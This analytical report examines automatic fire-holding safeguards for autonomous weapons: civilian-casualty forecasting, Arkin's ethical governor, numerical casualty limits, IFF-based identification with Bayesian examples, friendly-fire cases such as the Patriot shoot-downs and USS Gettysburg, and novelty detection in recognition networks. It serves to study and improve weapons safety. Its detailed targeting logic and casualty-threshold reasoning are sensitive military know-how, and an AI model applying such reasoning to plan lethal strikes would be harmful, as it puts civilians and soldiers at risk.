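The American method of estimating civilian harm does not count people whose presence planners cannot predict, such as pedestrians or drivers on a road. Live sensors could fill this important gap. A weapon that detected a bus entering the hazard area could hold fire until the bus left, even if the estimate made before launch was low.

The instruction also allows a method for moving targets that would suit an automatic hold. The analyst draws the hazard area around each civilian object on the target's likely route instead of around the target. The estimate is low if the target will be outside all of these areas when the warhead explodes. A weapon could store the areas as a map and hold fire whenever the target was likely to be inside one at impact. It would have to predict the target's position well in advance, because a lorry travelling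 at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres during a 20-second missile flight.

The method does not apply to machine guns, tank cannon or most aircraft guns, because the danger from these weapons depends on where the rounds land rather than on a large explosion. A ground robot with a machine gun would therefore need a different rule, perhaps one that checks for people along and beyond the line of fire.

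### How accurate the forecasts are

The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, such as those from an arms store that the bomb sets off. Defense Daily reports that in an American strike in west Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017, a guided bomb with a delayed fuse killed two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the US military, the bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved the strike if he had known.

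The snipers were real, so better target identification would not have helped. A casualty threshold, however low, would not have helped either if planners believed the building held no civilians. A separate rule to hold fire when nobody has observed a building recently might have stopped the strike, though it would also produce many false holds in bad weather.

It is hard to tell how often forecasts of civilian harm are wrong. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the American non-profit CNA, told Defense Daily that predicted and actual harm differ, and that the Pentagon needs statistics on its estimation tools. A Pentagon spokesman said it was generally not practical to isolate the effect of one tool. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later advised the Dutch group PAX, said the military had stopped on-the-ground investigations of strikes in 2015 and never checked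 its forecasts against the number of people killed. He said planners in 2003 relied on old census figures.

Without such checks, nobody can show that the estimates are calibrated. An automatic rule will hold fire unnecessarily if the estimates are too high, and allow strikes it should have stopped if they are too low. In the second case, the commander who set the limit may never find out.

### Limiting the chance of harm or the number of casualties

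A designer also has to decide what to limit, such as the probability that any civilian is harmed or the expected number of civilian casualties, which is the average over many similar strikes.

| Possible strike | Chance of any harm | Expected casualties | Limit of 5% on any harm | Limit of 0.5 expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of harming 50 people | 2% | 1 | No hold | Hold |
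| Certain to harm one person | 100% | 1 | Hold | Hold |
| 10% chance of harming one person | 10% | 0.1 | Hold | No hold |

The probability limit does not account for the number of people at risk, so it allows a small chance of a massacre. The limit on expected casualties rules this out but counts it the same as certain harm to one person. It also allows a one-in-ten chance of harming someone. The American method resembles a probability limit at levels 1 to 4 and a limit on expected casualties at level 5, although its population tables use maximum densities rather than averages.

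A designer especially worried about disasters could add a third limit, such as a hold when the chance of harming more than ten people exceeds 0.1%. This would stop the first strike in the table, but the limit would be hard to test. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, it would take about 3,000 comparable trials without such a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%.

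Small risks also add up. If a group of weapons made 100 independent strikes, each with a 2% chance of harming 50 people, there would be an 87% chance of at least one such disaster, and the expected total would be 100 casualties. Every strike would still be under the 5% limit. Commanders would therefore need a limit for the whole mission as well as for each engagement.

Either limit could be applied separately from the previous section's formula, which weighs a wrong engagement against a missed threat. The system would then hold fire whenever the limit was exceeded, regardless of the target's value. If civilian harm is only a term in the formula, a valuable enough target can outweigh any number of civilian casualties.

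### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a well-known prototype of an automatic hold. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a program that checks every lethal action a robot proposes before the robot can carry it out.

The program applies two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions rule out an action, such as an attack on a protected cultural site. Obligations, which come from the robot's orders and rules of engagement, require force against specified targets. The robot may fire only if the action breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. Otherwise the governor replaces the action with a "null response", so the default is not to fire. It also notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for another approach,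 and shows the operator which constraint the action might break.

The governor then searches for the least harmful way to attack a permitted target by estimating the damage from each combination of available weapon, aiming pattern and release position. People must supply a value for the target's military necessity, and the governor allows more collateral damage when that value is higher. If every combination would cause too much damage, the robot does not fire. The program can therefore apply a judgement about proportionality consistently, but only after people have made it.

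An operator can override the governor by stopping an attack it has permitted or ordering one it has refused. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a companion program that advises operators about their responsibility and examine the consequences of overrides. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that the system would send a message to military lawyers for review, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. But the lawyers would see it only after the shot, so a determined operator could still fire.

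The researchers tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the site. In another, the aircraft found enemy vehicles near civilian buildings, and the governor chose a way to attack that limited the damage. The simulation gave the program the facts it needed, such as which people were fighters and which buildings were civilian.

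The team did not show that the governor could establish those facts from real sensor data, forecast casualties accurately or cope with an enemy trying to deceive it. They also did not test it on a weapon in the field. Arkin told Hyman that he had received little or no feedback after handing in the project and did not know whether the Defense Department would use the design.

### When the target itself is the mistake

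A casualty forecast covers people near the target. If the target is a civilian, the forecast does not count that person's death, even if it is accurate about everyone else.

As noted earlier, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. CNA (2018) gives examples. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons, a sniper shot a farmer in a ditch after a firefight, and a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because they thought it was about to launch an attack. A forecast of civilian casualties might well have been low in the girls' case, since it would have treated them as targets and counted only other people nearby. Even a perfect forecast could therefore have prevented at most about half of these casualties. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff attribute most collateral damage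 incidents to misidentified targets.

The Afghanistan figure comes from a counter-insurgency in which fighters lived among civilians, so the share may differ in other wars. The case for checking a target's identity separately does not depend on the exact number. CNA argues that the most useful checks come well before anyone fires. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan put more effort into learning what normal civilian life looked like in an area before operating there. The available data suggest that this and other changes reduced civilian casualties without making missions less effective.

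The Tomahawk cruise missile strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 appears to have been an error of this kind. It killed at least 175 people, most of them children, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported that a US military inquiry had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data. At that point, investigators did not fully understand how the old data had reached US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region.

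The building had once belonged to an adjoining base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. According to NDTV's *US Missile Struck Iran School Due To 'Targeting Error' Using Outdated Data* (2026), it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The inquiry also examined whether AI played a part, but the preliminary findings do not establish that it did.

If planners believed that the school was still a military building, the American method would not have counted the children inside it as civilian casualties. The method includes a check on old information, but the check has become weaker. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 edition, images used for an estimate could be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if there was no sign of change. Under the 2015 edition, an analyst without an image from the past 90 days only had to tell the commander about the added risk. Even a recent image helps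 only if someone uses it to check what the building is for.

Later reporting suggests that software did warn planners about the data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", and that this had directly contributed to the strike. The sources are anonymous, and in July campaigners were still calling on Washington to release its findings. If the accounts are right, the planning software could raise an alert but not stop the target from going forward. A hold rule would have blocked the target until someone verified the information. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, whatever the software did.

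### Whether proportionality can have a number

American casualty limits grew out of a drone strike that was called off on 7 October 2001. The drone's crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four unidentified people were around him. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer who ran the drone cell at the time, told Defense Daily that Central Command later set limits in advance to settle such arguments. Under a limit of six, a commander could go ahead with four people present. The limit was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration.

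Commanders could ask to exceed these limits, and permission may not have been hard to get. Gersten recalled phoning the head of Central Command, Lloyd Austin, for authority to risk 15 civilian casualties, and said Austin always told him to use his own judgement. The Pentagon dropped the limits in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful.

Allegations about Israel's war in Gaza show how a limit on civilian deaths can be treated as permission to cause that many. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, an AI system that marked Palestinians as suspected militants and recommended them as targets. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the targets and other forces carried out the strikes. According to the officers,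 the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant early in the war, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. Such a short check leaves a lot of room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate scrutiny.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify or predict who was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal criteria. It also said it assessed each strike individually for military advantage and expected civilian harm.

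The main objection to any fixed number is that proportionality compares two things with no common unit. Civilian harm might be measured in casualties, but military advantage depends on the target, the battle and the moment. An attack expected to harm three civilians may be excessive if it would destroy only an empty lorry, while one expected to harm eight may be lawful if it would stop a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. A machine that treated a limit of five as the legal test would allow the first attack and block the second. Gersten similarly criticises cut-off values as an attempt to put a figure on a judgement that commanders have to make in the confusion of war. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

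People can support limits without claiming that the number measures proportionality. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without a cut-off value or something similar, commanders do not have to discuss what level of civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. He also argued that limits matter most for air forces, whose crews have little contact with the people below.

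On this view, a numerical limit supplements human judgement but does not replace it. The machine must hold fire when expected casualties exceed five, but a lower figure does not authorise it to fire. In the examples above, the decision to attack the rocket launcher would go to a commander, who could still approve it. A person would also have to judge the attack on the lorry, and could reject it even though it was under the limit.

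A limit on expected civilian harm is harder to keep as a minimum safeguard when nobody supervises the weapon after launch, because any attack below the limit then goes ahead. At activation, the commander would have to judge how much civilian harm each possible target could justify, and set the limit for the least valuable one. If the weapon might attack a single empty lorry, that limit could be zero, even if it might also find a rocket launcher.

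## Holding fire when a target's identity is uncertain

An identity hold stops a weapon from firing until there is enough evidence of what the target is and whose side it is on. Air-defence crews get much of this evidence from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. In two of the best-documented shoot-downs of friendly aircraft, IFF equipment had failed and the people relying on it did not know.

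### A coded question and an answer

An IFF interrogator on the ground, a ship or an aircraft sends a coded query, and a friendly transponder answers in code. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) mentions five modes, which can work together or separately. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq in 2003. Mode 4 is encrypted, so a transponder without the current key cannot answer correctly. American warships also use a newer encrypted mode, Mode 5. Civilian air traffic controllers use the same technology to track airliners.

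A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy without the key can rarely produce one. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. A friendly aircraft will also fail to reply if its transponder has lost power, has the wrong codes or is switched off, and the fault may instead be in the interrogator. Airliners cannot reply to encrypted military queries.

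Suppose that 90% of the aircraft in an area are friendly and 10% are hostile, and that 5% of the friendly ones and all of the hostile ones fail to reply. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile:

P(hostile | silent) = (0.10 × 1) ÷ (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.10 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 0.69

Out of 1,000 aircraft, 145 would be silent, of which 100 would be hostile and 45 friendly. Silence raises the probability that an aircraft is hostile from 0.10 to 0.69, but a weapon that fired at every silent aircraft would fire at a friendly one nearly one time in three. Under the illustrative thresholds set earlier, the machine would refer this case to a person.

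If 80% of the aircraft are friendly, 10% are civilian airliners and 10% are hostile, the probability that a silent one is hostile falls to about 0.42. This probability also depends heavily on how rare enemies are. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At that ratio, with 5% of friends silent, only about one silent track in 200 would be hostile.

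Repeating the query helps only if the failures are independent. If each query to a friendly aircraft failed at random 5% of the time, two silences would raise the probability of a foe in the first example to about 0.98. But a transponder without power cannot answer any query, so a second silence provides no new evidence. Software that treated the two silences as separate evidence would rate the aircraft as almost certainly a foe without good reason.

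### From evidence to a label

Crews therefore combine IFF with other evidence, all of which can mislead:

- A damaged friendly aircraft may have to leave its assigned flight corridor, and an enemy may fly along it.
- Speed and altitude easily separate an airliner from a ballistic missile. They are less useful for telling a descending fighter from some other kinds of missile.
- A radar signature or a camera image can show an aircraft's type, but opposing air forces sometimes fly the same type.
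- A data link such as Link 16, the American military's network for sharing tracks, lets one unit use what another has already identified. It also carries friendly aircraft's reports of their own positions. When the link fails, both disappear, and a wrong label can spread from one unit to many.

An identification matrix is a set of rules, fixed before an operation, that turns combinations of such evidence into a label. The matrix below is illustrative and does not come from a fielded system. It adds "suspect" to the four labels introduced earlier.

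| Evidence | Label | Effect on the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Valid encrypted IFF reply | Friend | Hold |
| Civilian transponder code that matches a flight plan and route | Neutral | Hold |
| No reply and little other evidence | Unknown | Hold under weapons tight, but not under weapons free |
| No reply, outside every corridor and heading for the defended area | Suspect | Hold and refer to a person |
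| No reply, and a signature and origin that match a known enemy type | Hostile | No identity hold, though someone must still have authorised the engagement |

The matrix also needs a rule for conflicting evidence, such as a valid reply from an aircraft with an enemy signature. The safest rule is to hold fire and refer the case, since either the signature or the reply could be wrong.

A transponder failure is more dangerous under weapons free, where it removes a friendly aircraft's protection, than under weapons tight, where the hold stays in place. But under weapons tight the weapon will let more attackers through, especially fast ones that leave no time to gather evidence.

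Missiles complicate both rules because they carry no transponders. Once a person or program has classified a track as a missile, the lack of a reply seems normal, so a misclassified friendly aircraft loses its main means of identification.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

American and allied forces deployed about 60 Patriot fire units for the invasion of Iraq. The units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence role, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board judged its missile defence a substantial success.

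Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same airspace as those nine missiles. If every flight had passed every fire unit once, Patriot crews would have had about 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in a million would then have produced two or three wrong engagements. There were two, out of 11 engagements by Hawley's count in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Errors per observation may have been extremely rare, but nearly one in five engagements was against a friendly aircraft.

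#### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery tracked it, and the battery crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew queried the track by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. The interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

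The British inquiry found eight contributory factors. One was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which combined a flight profile with other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The definition was based on the many such missiles available worldwide and was broad enough to include a jet starting to descend. The inquiry concluded that it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

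The aircraft and the battery both had IFF problems. Ground crew found the Tornado's Mode 4 transponder working before engine start, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. They thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that the cockpit might not have shown one. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the crew could not use them without knowing about the fault. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but it had no Mode 1 codes loaded. A Mode 1 query could have given the battery another chance to identify the aircraft, unless the same power failure had disabled both modes.

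The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The Patriot system did have an identity hold, since a valid Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the missile classification and the engagement. The system received no valid reply, so the hold never triggered and nobody had to override it. The crew's confirmation was a weak substitute because they were looking at the software's own symbol. The missing reply seemed to support that symbol, but the software had already counted it among its criteria. Waiting might have worked better, since the Ministry of Defence says the system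 would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But crews were trained under Patriot doctrine to engage early and trust the system.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the transponder failure for the misidentification and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules themselves as a cause.

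Theodore Postol, a physicist and weapons analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that the evidence supported the basic account. In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), he argued that the battery had not been recording data, so nobody could be certain it had queried the Tornado properly. He also asked how software could mistake a subsonic aircraft for a missile that flies at about twice the speed of sound. The inquiry found that the interrogator was working throughout, but does not mention a recording from the battery among its evidence. The Defense Science Board also acknowledged that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

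#### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders improvised another way to hold fire. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the incidents, says units left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

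On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false report to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order released the hold and the system fired. According to Hawley, as the interceptor neared the end of its flight, its own seeker searched for a missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

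The improvised hold worked at first, but the officer lifted it without intending to approve a shot. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. Changing the launchers' status removed the last barrier to firing at whatever target the software had selected, whereas a confirmation rule would have required someone to approve that particular target. An IFF hold on aircraft might not have helped, because the system was aiming at a supposed missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

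An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and a product of hindsight. False tracks had already been a problem. The Register quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, who described screens that showed non-existent missiles and sometimes labelled friendly aircraft as incoming missiles. Between the two shoot-downs, a Patriot radar tracked an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired at the battery.

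#### What changed afterwards

After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the engagement. This prevented further mistakes, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to get permission. In his view, the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so it is unknown how many Patriot would have failed to stop under the order. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017.

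Other recommended changes aimed to improve the evidence available to the crews. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and setting aside safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. It also wanted better data links and more operator control, because largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

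According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened Patriot officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and taught operators to question the system's labels. But according to Hawley, it did not lengthen training substantially, and similar errors still occurred in tests of new software.

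### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another. The ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

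The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that not all the units involved had received the air-defence plan. Observers on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so any aircraft still in the air seemed much more likely to be hostile, regardless of its transponder signal.

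Link 16 had been out for about three hours earlier in the evening and had often failed in the preceding weeks. IFF was also unreliable. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators describing out-of-date IFF displays, missing Mode 5 replies and replies that the ship's systems did not match to shared tracks. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

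The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working, so they treated a missing friendly identification as evidence about the aircraft, when the fault alone may have caused it. In the terms of the earlier example, they assumed that few friendly aircraft would appear silent, but the true share could have been far above 5%. If half of all friendly aircraft appeared silent, the probability that a silent aircraft was hostile would be about 0.18 instead of 0.69.

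The ship fired on two jets labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". That label could have triggered a hold, and under weapons tight it would have barred the shots except in self-defence. But the ship also misidentified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, and the captain decided to fire based on faulty evidence. Published accounts do not describe an automatic identity hold that the crew had to disable.

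Other people had a chance to intervene. At about the time of the first shot, a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly symbols on a track the ship had identified as a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The two launches were about a minute apart, but the carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

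Investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to inadequate joint training, too little challenge from the captain's crew and poor cohesion across the carrier group. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the group. The summary does not mention the equipment faults, although investigators considered them part of the cause.

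The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. Officials say they have since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, Gettysburg's combat system, and introduced 15 training initiatives. They also found that the IFF problem affected other Aegis ships. A useful addition would be a hold rule that makes the weapon give less weight to a missing IFF reply, or stop for human confirmation, whenever IFF or the data link is faulty.

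### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In another case, during the 2026 war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on the morning of 2 March, while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms the losses and reports that all six crew members ejected safely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) also lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

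The details are less certain. Up in the Sky's Dutch report *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) cites The Wall Street Journal's account that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three F-15Es, and says investigators were examining whether ground-based systems had played a part. Antena 3's Romanian report on the same account, *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), says Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar.

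If that is correct, someone moved the jets straight to the label that permits an attack. It is unclear whether the Kuwaiti fighter or its controllers had an identity hold, whether anyone queried the jets by IFF, or whether the transponders replied. Suggested explanations include a broken transponder and poor communication with ground controllers, but neither is established.

### Why ground combat is harder

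Most people and many vehicles on a battlefield carry no transponder. Suppose a street contains ten friendly soldiers with transponders, five enemy fighters and 85 civilians. If 5% of the transponders fail, an average of 90.5 people will not answer a query, and five of them will be fighters. The lack of a reply therefore raises the probability that someone is a fighter from 5% to only about 5.5%. A weapon could still protect most of the friendly soldiers by holding fire whenever it received a reply, but the transponders would not help it distinguish civilians from fighters.

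The other kinds of evidence are weaker too. Pedestrians have no equivalent of assigned corridors or flight plans. A person can pick up a weapon or surrender within seconds, whereas an aircraft usually stays on the same side for a whole flight. Buildings, smoke and crowds also hide much of the evidence from sensors. CNA therefore suggests trying autonomous weapons first in air defence and underwater warfare, where it says civilians are rare or easier to identify.

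Even soldiers who know the plan and have radios mistakenly fire on their own side. CNA reports that friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003. On 23 March that year, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. Investigators found communication problems and a battle plan that had changed during the fighting, and concluded that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had (U.S. Air Force, *Friendly fire investigation findings released*, 2004). An autonomous weapon whose hold rule relied on the planned positions of friendly troops could have fired on the Marines too.

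Systems that report friendly positions can reduce this problem. After the 2003 invasion, the US Army was reportedly speeding up work on one such system, Blue Force Tracking. But a vehicle's position report may not cover soldiers who have left the vehicle, and a delayed report can place soldiers on the wrong side of a street. A missing friendly symbol, like a missing IFF reply, does not show that a person is hostile.

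Several sources can also be wrong together. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. The reports agreed that somebody was there or that an enemy was near, but did not establish that the people at that location were the enemy. Software that combined the three reports as independent evidence that those people were hostile would have reached the same wrong conclusion with high confidence.

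Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that close ground combat requires human judgement. His own case is poor evidence that people identify targets reliably, since he decided with experienced soldiers and air support behind him. He acknowledges that software could have helped by comparing the reports and flagging contradictions. Under a rule that required positive hostile identification, a weapon would hold fire on almost everyone in a crowded street and would then have to refer many of those cases to a person looking at the same unclear evidence.

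## Holding fire when a threat matches no known pattern

The identity checks described so far depend on the target belonging to a category the software already has, such as fighter, airliner or missile, but some targets fall outside these categories. A weapon may encounter a type of drone that did not exist when engineers trained the recognition software, and the software may still give it a familiar label with high confidence. A novelty hold is designed to detect such out-of-distribution inputs and stop the weapon from acting on the label.

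### Three kinds of novelty

The simplest kind is a new object, which researchers call a semantic shift because the correct label is missing from the software's list. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a program that can distinguish cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an aeroplane, so any answer it can give is wrong.

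A known object can also appear in new conditions, such as a tank under snow or a lorry scanned by radar from a steeper angle, which is called covariate shift. The correct label is among those the software can assign, but the software may or may not choose it, so a hold could prevent a mistake or stop a proper engagement.

The third kind is a new combination of familiar behaviours. A drone swarm might include aircraft carrying explosives, aircraft carrying cameras, and decoys. If each drone matches a known type, a detector that checks them one at a time will find nothing unusual, even if no defender has faced such a raid before. To notice the combination, software would have to score the whole group, including its size, spacing, timing and mix of types. Engineers have far fewer recordings of raids than pictures of drones, which makes it harder to define a normal raid.

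### Why a wrong label can come with high confidence

Most recognition software assumes a closed set, meaning that every object it meets will belong to a class from its training. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on finding aircraft in radar images, contrasts this with open-set recognition, which allows for unknown classes. In a typical closed-set network, the last step turns a raw score z for each class into a probability:

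p(class c) = exp(z_c) ÷ the sum of exp(z) over all known classes

The network's class probabilities always add up to 1, so nothing is left over for "none of these". If the only classes are "tank" and "lorry", and a combine harvester scores 8 for tank and 3 for lorry, the network outputs a 99.3% probability that it is a tank.

The network also learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. Li and colleagues point out that a program that distinguishes lorries from cars may confidently label a dog as a lorry if the dog shares the features that set lorries apart. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits gave its top class an average probability of 91% even when the input was random noise.

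Changed conditions cause the same trouble when the network relies on something that changes with them, such as the background in Shaya's radar tests. New combinations also cause it. A program trained to label raids as either "reconnaissance" or "attack" has to put a mixed swarm in one category, and will do so confidently if the swarm has enough of the features that usually distinguish that category from the other.

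### One input through a novelty detector

A recognition network reduces an image to a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called features, which its final layer uses to choose a label. A novelty detector usually turns these features, or the network's final probabilities, into a single score and compares it with a threshold. If the score marks the image as too unfamiliar, the weapon holds fire and, if possible, refers the case to a person. Otherwise, it proceeds to its other checks.

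Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, which is the maximum class probability:

S(x) = the largest p(class c) for input x

A low score suggests an unfamiliar input, because unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower probabilities than familiar ones. The score needs no extra training and often works, but it fails whenever the network assigns a high probability to a wrong answer.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead measured how far an input's features lie from those of known examples. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which in its squared form is:

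D²(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the input's list of features, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Dividing by this spread makes a small departure from the average count more in a feature that varies little than in one that varies a lot.

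Suppose a network has two independent features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Tanks average 10 on the first and 5 on the second, while lorries average 4 and 5. An unknown machine scores 10 and 8. Its squared distance is 36 from the average tank ((0 ÷ 2)² + (3 ÷ 0.5)²) and 45 from the average lorry ((6 ÷ 2)² + (3 ÷ 0.5)²). If the features follow a bell curve, 99% of tanks have a squared distance below about 9.2, so the detector flags the machine as unfamiliar.

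A classifier using the same measurements would not detect this. If tanks and lorries are equally common, the probability that the object is a tank depends only on the difference between the two distances. Here the difference is 9, which gives a probability of 0.989. A perfectly average tank, with distances of 0 and 9, gets the same probability. If every tank in the area is hostile, a weapon using the illustrative firing threshold of 0.98 from earlier would fire at both.

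Engineers normally set the novelty threshold using familiar examples, because they have no examples of threats they cannot foresee. If they set it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, they accept a false hold in about one familiar case in 20. They do not know in advance what share of unfamiliar inputs will also pass.

### What works better, and what still fails

Lee and colleagues trained a network on everyday photographs and tested it on pictures of house numbers. With thresholds set to pass 95% of the familiar photographs, the maximum class probability flagged 32.5% of the house numbers, the basic Mahalanobis score flagged 54.5%, and a refined version flagged 96.4%. Later research found that such results depend heavily on the network and on what counts as unfamiliar.

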